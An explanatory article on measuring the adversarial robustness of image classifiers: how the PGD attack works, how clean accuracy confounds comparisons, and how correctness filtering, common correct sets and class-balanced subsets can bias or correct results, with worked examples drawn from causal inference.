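# Controlling confounds in adversarial robustness experiments: correctness filtering, balanced subsets and matched accuracy

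## What a robustness experiment measures and what can distort it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly in image classifiers, programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. To learn what makes a classifier more or less robust, they train or download several models, attack each one and compare the results. But two models usually differ in more than one way. If one has larger filters and also classifies unaltered images more accurately, either difference could explain a gap in robustness, as could the choice of images or attack. Three controls address parts of this problem, though each can introduce a distortion of its own. Correctness filtering scores only the images that a model classified correctly before the attack. Balanced subsets contain equal numbers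 of images from each class or population group. Accuracy matching compares models that do about equally well on unaltered images.

### Images, perturbations and attacks

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier computes a score for every class from those numbers and outputs the class with the highest score. Experiments in this field often use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images.

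An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes the classifier get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 on ImageNet. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

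The standard method of searching for a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. The attack needs a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value so as to raise the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this:

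1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value now lies more than ε from the original, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then check the label.

In symbols, one round is

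x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where y is the correct label, L the loss and Π the projection. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The attack may start it at 105 and push it to 107. The next push, to 109, overshoots, and the projection returns it to 108.

Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. But a failed search does not prove that no perturbation exists, so robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce and colleagues stress. Their benchmark, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks (two of them variants of PGD), each run only on the images that survived the earlier ones.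 Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for the entry from the same paper. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and it may do so more for one model than for another.

### Four measures and the identity that links three of them

If a model classifies C of N test images correctly, and S of those C are still correct after an attack, its clean accuracy is C/N and its robust accuracy is S/N. The C images are called the model's correct set, and the attack success rate is the share of them that the attack turns into errors, (C − S)/C. Perturbation distance is the size of the smallest change found that makes the model misclassify an image, and researchers usually report its mean or median.

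Since S/N equals C/N times S/C, and S/C is one minus the attack success rate,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the identity in this form. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives it rearranged, with attack success equal to one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. Robustness papers normally report both accuracies, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*, so readers can use the second form to calculate the attack success rate themselves.

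The identity also shows how two valid measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, model A might have 90% clean accuracy and lose half of its correctly classified images to the attack, while model B has 75% clean accuracy and loses 45% of its own.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 75% | – |
| Attack success, own correct set | 50% | 45% | B |
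| Robust accuracy | 45% | 41.25% | A |
| Attack success, all images | 55% | 58.75% | A |

Of 10,000 images, A still classifies 4,500 correctly under attack and B classifies 4,125. The attack overturns a smaller share of B's correct answers, but B has fewer correct answers to start with. B would have the higher robust accuracy only if the attack overturned fewer than 40% of them. Between 40% and 50%, B is more robust by attack success rate, but A is more robust by robust accuracy.

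The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 contained such a pair in April 2026. The eighth-ranked model had 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the twelfth had 88.74% and 66.10%. The identity gives attack success rates of 28.5% and 25.5%, so sorting by attack success would put the twelfth model ahead of the eighth. The bottom entry, an ordinary network trained with no defence, had 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy.

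The table includes the last row because papers count attack success differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by all test images, so an image that the model already got wrong normally counts as a success for the attacker. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) counts an image as adversarial only if the model classified the original correctly, so that a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy does not inflate the figure. Both measures are called attack success, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that work without access to a model's internals, cites reported success rates of 92.2% and 100% for two attacks on the same ImageNet network, and argues that such figures are not directly comparable when papers define success differently.

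The identity holds only if S counts images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Attacking a misclassified image can accidentally push it into the right class, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions as a source of underestimated success rates. If this happened to 100 of model A's 1,000 initial errors, its accuracy on the attacked images would be 46%, and the identity would give a success rate of 48.9% instead of the actual 50%.

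Measuring perturbation distance does not require a budget fixed in advance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a version of this measure to study image resolution, recording the mean squared change per pixel value at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of images. For a network that classified photographs of vegetable seeds, the figure fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ for images 64 pixels wide to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ for images 400 pixels wide. A budget large enough for 100% success at both sizes would have hidden this tenfold difference. However, unequal accuracy can still distort comparisons of distance. If any misclassified point counts as adversarial, an image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero. Suppose model A classifies 90% of images correctly and model B 75%, and that those images need an average change of 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. Averaged over all images, the distances are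 0.90 for A and 0.825 for B, which again reverses the order.

I would not call any one of these measures the correct one.

Robust accuracy is useful for choosing a classifier to deploy because it also counts the errors the classifier makes without an attack. For testing whether a design choice makes correct answers harder to overturn, the attack success rate or the distance on correctly classified images is better suited, although each model is then scored on a different set of images.

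### Confounders, mediators and kernel size

Kernel size is one design choice that researchers study in this way. Many image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small square window of weights over their input, multiply each weight by the value beneath it, and add up the products to get one number of the output. Kernel size is the width of that window in pixels. A window of width 3 has 9 weights for each pair of input and output channels (a channel is one grid of numbers, such as the red values of a photograph), and a window of width 7 has 49. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels therefore has 36,864 weights at width 3 and 200,704 at width 7. A larger kernel thus makes the network bigger as well as widening the area on which each output number depends. The increase in size may affect robustness by itself, since Mądry and colleagues found that a network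 needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

Kernel size may affect robustness directly, and clean accuracy may affect it too. If changing the kernel changes the accuracy, accuracy is a mediator, a factor through which kernel size produces part of its effect. If accuracy differs for some other reason, for example because the team trained the large-kernel networks for longer, accuracy is a confounder. Epidemiologists use the word a little more strictly. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) describes a confounder as typically a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. In comparisons of models, it is more useful to count as a confounder any factor that affects robustness and differs between the models for reasons other than the variable under study.

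Clean accuracy affects robust accuracy partly through simple arithmetic. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that ResNet-101, a convolutional network, had a clean accuracy of 71.0% and a robust accuracy of 42.2% under AutoAttack. ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, had 74.7% and 49.7%. If ResNet-101 had the same clean accuracy as ViT-B/16 and the attack's success rate against it stayed the same, its robust accuracy would be 44.4%. Unequal clean accuracy therefore accounts for about two of the 7.5 points between the networks' robust accuracies. The remaining difference does not isolate the effect of architecture, because ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation (random alteration of the training images). Reznik and colleagues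 were studying agreement between models and human viewers, and they decline to attribute differences in that agreement to architecture because they had not controlled how the models were made.

Ho writes that researchers who want the total effect should generally adjust for confounders but not for mediators. In his example, a health survey found that people who met the recommended level of physical activity had lower values of a blood marker for diabetes. The difference was 1.7 mmol/mol after adjustment for age, sex and education, and 1.5 after further adjustment for obesity. Which figure is right depends on whether obesity is a result of inactivity or a cause of it, which cannot be determined from the survey data.

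Adjusting for a mediator can increase the estimated effect, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. In their simulation, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking, because education reduces smoking and smoking raises the risk. Matching on a mediator adjusts for it, as regression does. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, has the same structure. It makes correct answers harder to overturn but lowers clean accuracy. In Bunzel's four comparisons with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. This loss lowers robust accuracy, while the lower attack success rate raises it, so a comparison at equal clean accuracy would overstate the total gain. Such a comparison would estimate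 the effect of adversarial training with the mediator held constant, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls the controlled direct effect and which is a legitimate quantity but different from the total effect.

Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can assign the exposure themselves. If a team trains every network by the same recipe and changes only the kernel, any systematic difference in clean accuracy comes from the kernel, so accuracy is a mediator. Researchers who compare downloaded models can't be as sure that the kernel caused the difference.

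### What a controlled comparison has to settle

Before running an attack, a researcher has to choose the attack, which images to score, how many and in what proportions, and the accuracy at which to compare the models. These choices can change which model looks more robust, as two networks that Reznik and colleagues tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet images show. XCiT-S12, a transformer, had 74.5% clean accuracy, and WRN-50-2, a convolutional network, had 69.6%. XCiT-S12 had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (43.1% against 42.4%) but lower robust accuracy under PGD with 100 steps (46.0% against 48.4%). Even under AutoAttack, WRN-50-2 looks more robust when only the images each network classified correctly are scored, because the attack succeeded on about 39% of them for WRN-50-2 and 42% for XCiT-S12. XCiT-S12's lead in robust accuracy under AutoAttack amounts to seven images, which is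 weak evidence that it is the more robust network.

The choice of images to score also varies between studies, and sometimes within one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, describes those paths using 3,000 images per model that the model classified correctly before the attack, but it measures robust accuracy separately, without that filter. Class proportions also affect an average score. In one ten-class dataset that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built, two classes supply 8,611 of the 17,411 images, so they would carry about half the weight in an average over all images.

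*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known advice on running such tests. It recommends that researchers state precisely what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They should design attacks against the particular defence, check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate, and plot the success rate against the perturbation budget, increasing the budget until the success rate reaches 100%. They should also report clean accuracy, describe every attack with its settings, and release their code and trained models. The paper warns that the items on its checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

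Nearly all of this serves to establish whether a single defence works. Carlini and colleagues want clean accuracy reported because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless, but they give no procedure for comparing two models whose clean accuracies differ. The closest they come is a rule for combining attacks, which judges each image by the strongest attack on it so that nobody can declare one defence better against attack X and another better against attack Y. Applied to XCiT-S12 and WRN-50-2, that rule would settle the disagreement between PGD and AutoAttack, but not the one between robust accuracy and attack success. Their only comment on whether an image must be classified correctly before it can count as attacked is a footnote saying that the requirement varies from paper to paper.

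## Scoring only the images a model gets right

Correctness filtering scores only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the model had already misclassified an image, a wrong prediction after the attack is no evidence that the attack worked.

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) studies models that predict the label of one table row from other, labelled rows, and an attack that plants false rows among the labelled ones. Alparslan leaves out every row that a model got wrong without the attack, because nobody could attribute those errors to the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that process video, sound and text together, likewise counts attack success only over answers that were originally correct. Some measurements make little sense without this filter. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* records the first attack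 step after which a model's label is wrong, and a model that was wrong from the start would usually "fail" at step one however well it resists attack.

### Own and common correct sets

A study that compares several models can score each model on its own correct set or score all of them on the common correct set, which contains only the images that every model classifies correctly.

Scoring each model on its own correct set is simpler because each model can be tested without running the others, but the models are then scored on different sets of images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attack three defended classifiers that get 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images right, and they note that the filtered images may differ between models. Drawing the same number of images for each model does not solve this. *Geometry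 Is Not Robustness* uses 3,000 images per model, for models with clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, so the sets are the same size but may contain different images. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, use own correct sets for their main results, then repeat the analysis on the 327 images that all 18 of their ImageNet models classify correctly.

None of this matters when comparing two attacks on one model. The model gives its first answer before any attack begins, so the choice of attack cannot change which images pass the filter. Shirian and colleagues study attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes to an image, and test the effect of also capping the change to any single pixel value. Against one CIFAR-10 network, an attack succeeded on 96.04% of images without the cap and on 92.65% with a cap of 16/255. Both figures refer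 to the same images, so the drop of 3.4 points comes from the attack. Similarly, when Alparslan planted one copy of a row with the wrong label, it flipped on average 53% of the correct predictions of a model called TabICL. A copy with the true label flipped almost none on the same rows.

Alparslan is more careful when comparing TabICL with a second model, TabPFN, and compares them by dataset rather than by row. TabICL was right on 1,307 of 1,480 rows and TabPFN on 1,316. Both models must therefore have been right on at least 1,143 of the same rows, so they were scored on largely the same data. When accuracies are further apart, the difference between the two sets of rows can determine the result. Keeping only the correctly classified rows also undoes the equal class proportions with which the rows were drawn.

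### An example with easy and hard images

Suppose a test set has 60 easy and 40 hard images. Model A correctly classifies all the easy images and 30 of the hard ones. Model B correctly classifies all the easy images and 10 of the hard ones, and A also gets those 10 right. The models resist the attack equally well, each withstanding it on 60% of the easy images and 10% of the hard images it classifies correctly. I assume that A's 10% rate is the same for the hard images both models get right and those only A gets right.

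| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images correct, then still correct under attack | 60, then 36 | 60, then 36 |
| Hard images correct, then still correct under attack | 30, then 3 | 10, then 1 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 39% | 37% |
| Survival on own correct set | 39/90 = 43.3% | 37/70 = 52.9% |
| Survival on common correct set | 37/70 = 52.9% | 37/70 = 52.9% |

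Survival is one minus the attack success rate. Model A leads by two points on robust accuracy, model B leads by 9.5 points on survival when each is scored on its own correct set, and they tie on survival on the common correct set. The tie correctly shows that neither model's correct answers are harder to overturn, since the two models resist attack equally well on each kind of image.

When each model is scored only on the images it classifies correctly without an attack, Model B's lead comes entirely from the mix of images. Hard images make up a third of A's correct set but only a seventh of B's. A gets 20 more hard images right than B, which adds 20 fragile images to the set A is scored on, and A misclassifies 18 of them under attack.

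Measuring perturbation distance instead of survival would have the same problem. If a successful attack requires a change of size 2 on easy images and 0.5 on hard ones, the mean distance over the images each model classifies correctly is 1.50 for A and 1.79 for B. Over the images both models classify correctly, it is 1.79 for both.

The same effect could explain why WRN-50-2 beat XCiT-S12 in the previous section when only correctly classified images counted. XCiT-S12 classified 49 more of the 1,000 images correctly without an attack and seven more under AutoAttack. Suppose XCiT-S12 got every image right that WRN-50-2 did, plus 49 others. If fewer than seven of those 49 survived the attack, XCiT-S12 would be ahead on the images that both models classified correctly. The published percentages are not enough to tell whether this happened.

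### Why filtering can bias the comparison

The argument against comparing models on their own correct sets has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model classifies an image correctly is an outcome of that model, like its behaviour under attack.
2. The variable under study, such as kernel size, may change which images the model classifies correctly.
3. The images that enter or leave the correct set as a result are easier or harder to attack than the rest.
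4. So the correct sets contain different mixtures of images, and the comparison combines the effect of the variable with the effect of the mixture.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second fails when only the attack varies, but it holds for nearly any change to a network's design or training, and it can hold even if clean accuracy stays the same. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one model gets 60 easy and 20 hard ones right and another gets 50 easy and 30 hard ones right, and that easy and hard images survive the attack at the same rates as in the example. Both models have 80% clean accuracy, but the first survives on 47.5% of the images it gets right and the second on 41.3%.

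Only the third premise needs evidence. If hard images withstood the attack 60% of the time, as easy ones do, A and B would both score 60% on their own correct sets and the filter would do no harm. Hard images plausibly withstand it less often, because when a model only just gets an image right, the correct class scores barely above the runner-up and a small change can reverse their order. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) offers some support. It compares images on which ordinary noise or a change of contrast altered at least one model's label with images on which neither did. Attacks computed on one model fooled other models much more often on the first group. This shows that images differ greatly in fragility, even among those that all seven of the study's models classify correctly. It does not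 directly show that the extra images a more accurate model gets right are the fragile ones, which a researcher would have to check for the models at hand.

Social scientists call the same mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable. In an experiment, the treatment is whatever the researcher assigns, and a post-treatment variable is anything measured afterwards that the treatment could have affected. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) gives the example of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose a researcher assigns students to the class at random and then looks only at those whose interest in politics is low afterwards. The class will have raised the interest of students who were inclined to become interested, many of them from better-off families, so the students who took it and still have low interest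 are a poorer and less engaged group than the low-interest students who did not take it. They may vote less, and the class may appear to reduce turnout even if it did not.

In simplified form, their equation for a comparison of this kind is

measured difference = treatment effect + γ × (U₁ − U₀),

where U₁ and U₀ are the averages of some background factor among the treated and untreated cases that remain after selection, and γ is the effect of that factor on the outcome. In the image example the factor is the share of hard images, and a hard image has a survival rate 50 points lower than an easy one. With A as the treated case, the treatment effect is zero and the measured difference is −50 × (1/3 − 1/7), or −9.5 points, which is exactly the gap in the table.

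Montgomery and colleagues stress that this bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not remove it. A test set of 50,000 images in the same proportions would still give 43.3% and 52.9%, with narrower confidence intervals.

They also produced the bias in a real experiment. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a judge, and for a randomly chosen group it mentioned that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Across all respondents, this mention lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. Among people who placed themselves close to the judge politically, it appeared to raise support by 0.257, and among the rest to lower it by 0.460. The positive effect came from comparing different people, because the mention made the judge seem more conservative, and so those who felt close to the judge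 after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without it (4.63 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale).

The mistake is common even among experienced experimental researchers. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of all 75 studies dropped cases based on such a variable.

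A test of image classifiers has an advantage over all of these experiments because every model can classify every image, so two models can be compared on the same images without any balancing. Scoring each model only on the images it gets right loses this advantage, because the two models may then be scored on different images.

### Principal strata, and why they are visible here

Principal stratification, introduced by Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin in 2002, is a way to define a valid comparison. It groups cases by what would happen to them under each treatment, instead of by what did happen under the one they received. The treatment cannot change which group a case belongs to, so comparing outcomes within a group is valid.

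Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, explains this with an invented drug trial. The outcome is quality of life after two years, which is undefined for patients who have died by then.

| Patients | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | none |
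| Live only if untreated | 20% | none | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | none | none |

The drug raises quality of life by 200 points among people who live either way, the only group that has a value under both treatments. But a researcher who compares survivors would conclude that the drug saves lives and lowers quality of life. The treated survivors average 700, because one third of them live either way and two thirds live only if treated. The untreated survivors average 750, because half of them live either way and half live only if untreated. Rubin's rule is that a causal effect has to be a comparison of the two outcomes on a common subset of cases.

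In the close parallel with image classifiers, being classified correctly corresponds to being alive, and resisting the attack corresponds to quality of life. Each model's own correct set corresponds to the observed survivors under one treatment, and the common correct set to the patients who would live under either treatment. In the easy/hard example, both models are right on 70 images, only A is right on 20, only B on none, and neither on 10.

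Classifiers are much easier to study than patients, because a researcher can run two classifiers on every image and record which group each image falls into. A patient either receives the drug or does not, so nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, point out that researchers therefore cannot tell who the always-survivors are without strong assumptions. Without those assumptions, the observed data in Rubin's example allow any effect between −200 and +200.

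However, the researcher can see these groups only for the particular networks they trained. If the question is about kernel size in general, there are many possible networks for each kernel size, one per seed. An image that both networks get right may, after retraining with different seeds, be classified correctly only by the larger-kernel network. Scoring only the images that every trained copy gets right would keep the set the same across those seeds, but would make it smaller.

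A similar problem can appear later in an experiment, because some quantities are defined only for images on which the attack succeeds. Shirian and colleagues measured how visible their perturbations were, using only successful attacks. Their cap changed which attacks succeeded, so they also compared visibility on the images where the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. This comparison also uses a common set, but selects images by whether the attack succeeded instead of whether the model classified them correctly before the attack.

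### What the common correct set costs

Using the common correct set means that all models are tested on the same images, but these images are easier on average than the full test set. In the example, 60% of the test images are easy, compared with 86% of the common correct set (60 of 70). Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that all seven of their models classified correctly. They acknowledge that this removes images that are hard for at least one model, and describe the result as a best-case analysis.

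The common correct set also shrinks as models are added, and it shrinks faster when their mistakes overlap less. The three classifiers of Shirian and colleagues make 1,294, 1,826 and 994 errors on 10,000 images. If the two better models erred only on images that the weakest also gets wrong, the set would have 8,174 images. If no two models erred on the same image, it would have 5,886, and if their errors were independent, about 6,400. Ten models with 90% clean accuracy and independent errors would all be correct on only about 35% of the test images.

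The set of images that every model gets right can't be larger than the set the weakest model gets right. The models that Su and colleagues compared range from a small MobileNet with 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet to NASNet with 82.7%. On a typical sample of 1,000 images, the MobileNet alone would limit the shared set to about 415, and at least about half of the images that NASNet gets right would be excluded. Leaving out one very weak model may therefore improve such a comparison more than collecting many new images.

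The common correct set depends on which models are compared, so the scores do too. Suppose a third model joins A and B and gets only the easy images right. The common correct set shrinks to the 60 easy images, and survival for A and B rises from 52.9% to 60%, although neither model has changed. Adding a model can even reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose two models share 60 easy and 20 hard correct images. The first withstands attack on 39 easy images and no hard ones, and the second on 36 easy and four hard ones, so the second leads by 40 to 39. If a third model gets all the easy images right but none of the hard ones, the hard images drop out and the first leads by 39 to 36. Survival rates on common correct sets are therefore not comparable between papers that test different sets of models.

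The set also leaves out every image that only the better model gets right. In the example there are 20 of these, and A keeps two of them under attack. Those two images are the whole of A's lead in robust accuracy. In general, for N test images,

robust accuracy of A − robust accuracy of B = (a − b + a′ − b′)/N,

where a and b are the numbers of common-set images that A and B keep under attack, a′ is the number that A keeps among images only A gets right, and b′ is the same for B. Here it is (37 − 37 + 2 − 0)/100. The common correct set measures the first two terms and drops the others, although those two images would count for someone choosing a model to deploy.

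Medical statisticians have made much the same complaint about principal strata. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (2023) objects that these strata describe an unknown part of the population, and that their role in a decision is unclear when that part is small. For classifiers, the part is known, at least on labelled test images, but it may still be small. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) cites the further criticism that nobody can observe a patient's stratum when choosing a treatment. The same problem arises in deployment, where nobody can know whether both models will classify a new, unlabelled image correctly.

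A result on the common correct set therefore applies only to images that all of the compared models classify correctly. In the example, A and B are equally hard to fool on those images. This does not show that they are equally robust on the whole test set or on hard images in general, since only 10 of the 40 hard images are left. A figure on a model's own correct set accurately describes that model's correct answers (an attacker overturns 56.7% of A's), but the gap between two models' figures compares results on different sets of images.

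### Test sets built from one model's errors

Some test sets instead keep the images or questions that a reference model gets wrong, usually to make the benchmark harder. This selection puts the reference model at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality.

Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds might each get 80 of 100 images right. Both might be wrong on the same 10 images, and each wrong on 10 more that the other gets right. On a test set made of the first network's 20 errors, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 50%. On a test set made of the second network's errors, the scores are swapped. The networks are equally accurate, so which one looks better depends only on which network's errors make up the test set.

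Models closely related to the reference model share part of its handicap. For example, a third network that gets 80 images right but shares 18 of the first network's errors would score 10% on the first network's test set, while the second network would score 50%.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this pattern in language models. It used AFLite, an algorithm that drops test examples that simple classifiers can predict from a chosen model's internal features, leaving those that are hard for that model. The study ranked a group of models on the full test sets and again on the filtered ones. No model's rank improved when the filtering had used the pretrained model it was built on. The paper concludes that such sets can be unfairly hard for models built on the one used for filtering.

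If a researcher selects images because an attack fooled one network, that network's robust accuracy on them is zero by construction, and no other network can score lower. Selecting images that a reference network classifies correctly instead favors that network on clean accuracy, because it scores 100% on them.

It is safer to select the images with a reference model from outside the comparison. The variable under study cannot affect that model's answers, so the selection does not condition on an outcome of the compared models, and every model is tested on the same images. The selection may still bias the results for or against whichever compared model most resembles the reference. A researcher can check for this by repeating the selection with a second, unrelated reference model.

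### Reporting several scores, or scores by difficulty

Survival on each model's own correct set is not a fair comparison between models, but it is worth reporting because it uses every relevant image, and a study of attacks on correct answers should not discard those of its best model. The simplest remedy is to report it alongside robust accuracy on all images, survival on the common correct set, clean accuracy and the size of each set.

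The three scores are more useful together than alone. In the example, the gap between the models is large on their own correct sets but disappears on the common correct set, which shows that the gap came from the images. If B had kept its lead on the common correct set, that would be good evidence that its correct answers to those images are harder to overturn. Robust accuracy has a causal interpretation without filtering, for the same reason that *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities* gives for clinical trials, where it is uncontroversial to compare outcome probabilities over everyone assigned to each treatment.

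Clean accuracy has to be reported alongside them because users weigh the errors differently. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Model A's 20-point advantage on unaltered images could matter more to a user in that position than everything else in the table.

According to Bunzel, papers normally report two accuracies. Readers cannot calculate the common-set figure from these because they do not show which images both models classify correctly. Even readers who knew that A and B have 70 correct images in common would not know how many of A's 20 other correct images survived the attack. If all 20 did, A's survival on the common correct set would be 19 of 70, or 27.1%. If none did, it would be 39 of 70, or 55.7%. Readers could calculate the figure if papers published two yes-or-no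 entries per image and model, one for correctness before the attack and one for correctness after it. Publishing these takes almost no extra work once the experiment has been run.

The other remedy is to report results by difficulty. In the example, this removes B's apparent advantage entirely, because both models survive on 60% of the easy images and 10% of the hard images they classify correctly. These two rates can still be combined into a single figure. Weighting them by the shares of easy and hard images in the whole test set gives 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% for each model. Unlike survival on the common correct set, this figure does not change when a weaker model is added to the comparison.

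Rubin uses the drug trial to show how a good background measurement can help recover the correct effect. Suppose doctors record quality of life before treatment, and it is around 800 for patients who live either way, 500 for those who live only if treated, 900 for those who live only if untreated, and 300 for those who die either way. These scores can then be used to tell the hidden groups apart and calculate the correct effect of +200. This works because the scores are recorded before treatment, so the treatment cannot affect them.

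Image difficulty ratings also need to be independent of the models being compared. Dividing images by how many of those models get them right would bring the original problem back. Ozbulak and colleagues' noise test has the same weakness if it is run on those models. Ratings from people, or from a varied group of models outside the study, avoid the problem if the researcher fixes them before looking at the attack results.

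Images also vary in difficulty within the "easy" and "hard" groups. If A's 20 extra hard images are harder than the 10 it shares with B, A's survival rate on hard images will still be too low for a fair comparison. Splitting the images more finely soon leaves very few in each group, and B's 10% on hard images is already based on one surviving image out of ten. Where there are enough images, I would report results by difficulty within the common correct set, which compares the models on identical images and shows whether they differ on the hard ones.

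## Balancing classes and groups in the test subset

Classifiers usually resist attack better on some classes of image than on others, so average robustness over a test subset depends on how many images of each class it contains. A subset can be balanced by class, with equally many images for each label the model can output, or by group, with equally many for each group of people in the data, such as men and women. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, point out that "fair" adversarial training of image classifiers often equalises performance across classes, which doesn't specifically address differences between groups.

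Balancing the groups does not balance the classes within them. Suppose a model predicts whether people have a high income, and an attack leaves its correct predictions unchanged for 90% of low earners and 60% of high earners, for both men and women. If high earners make up 30% of the correctly classified men and 10% of the correctly classified women, the attack leaves 81% of the correct predictions unchanged for men and 87% for women, even if the subset has equal numbers of each. For a fair comparison, both groups also need the same share of high earners.

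### Balancing the training data is a different step

Unlike balancing the training data, balancing the test subset changes only the measurement and not the model. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Its method reached 37.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack over all classes, but 30.55% on the rare ones. A balanced test subset would give the rare classes the same weight as the others without improving the network's accuracy on them. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reports an equally weighted average of this kind, the mean of the per-class accuracies under AutoAttack, as "balanced robustness".

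Equalising accuracy during training can even lower robustness. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove this for a classifier that separates two equally common classes of points on a line with a single threshold. In one of their examples, one class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 5. By their formulas, the most accurate threshold is about 0.79, which misclassifies 4% of the tight class and 48% of the wide one. Equalising the error rates moves the threshold to −0.67, where both are 37%. That is close to the centre of the tight class, so many more points lie near the threshold. The share of all points that the classifier gets right but could get wrong after a shift of 0.1 rises from 0.8% to 2.3%.

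### How filtering upsets class balance

Correctness filtering can unbalance a test set that starts out balanced. Suppose the set contains 500 cats and 500 cars, and for each of two models, 20% of the correctly classified cats and 70% of the correctly classified cars survive the attack.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cats correct, then still correct under attack | 300, then 60 | 180, then 36 |
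| Cars correct, then still correct under attack | 300, then 210 | 420, then 294 |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Share of cats in own correct set | 50% | 30% |
| Survival on own correct set | 45% | 55% |
| Robust accuracy | 27% | 33% |

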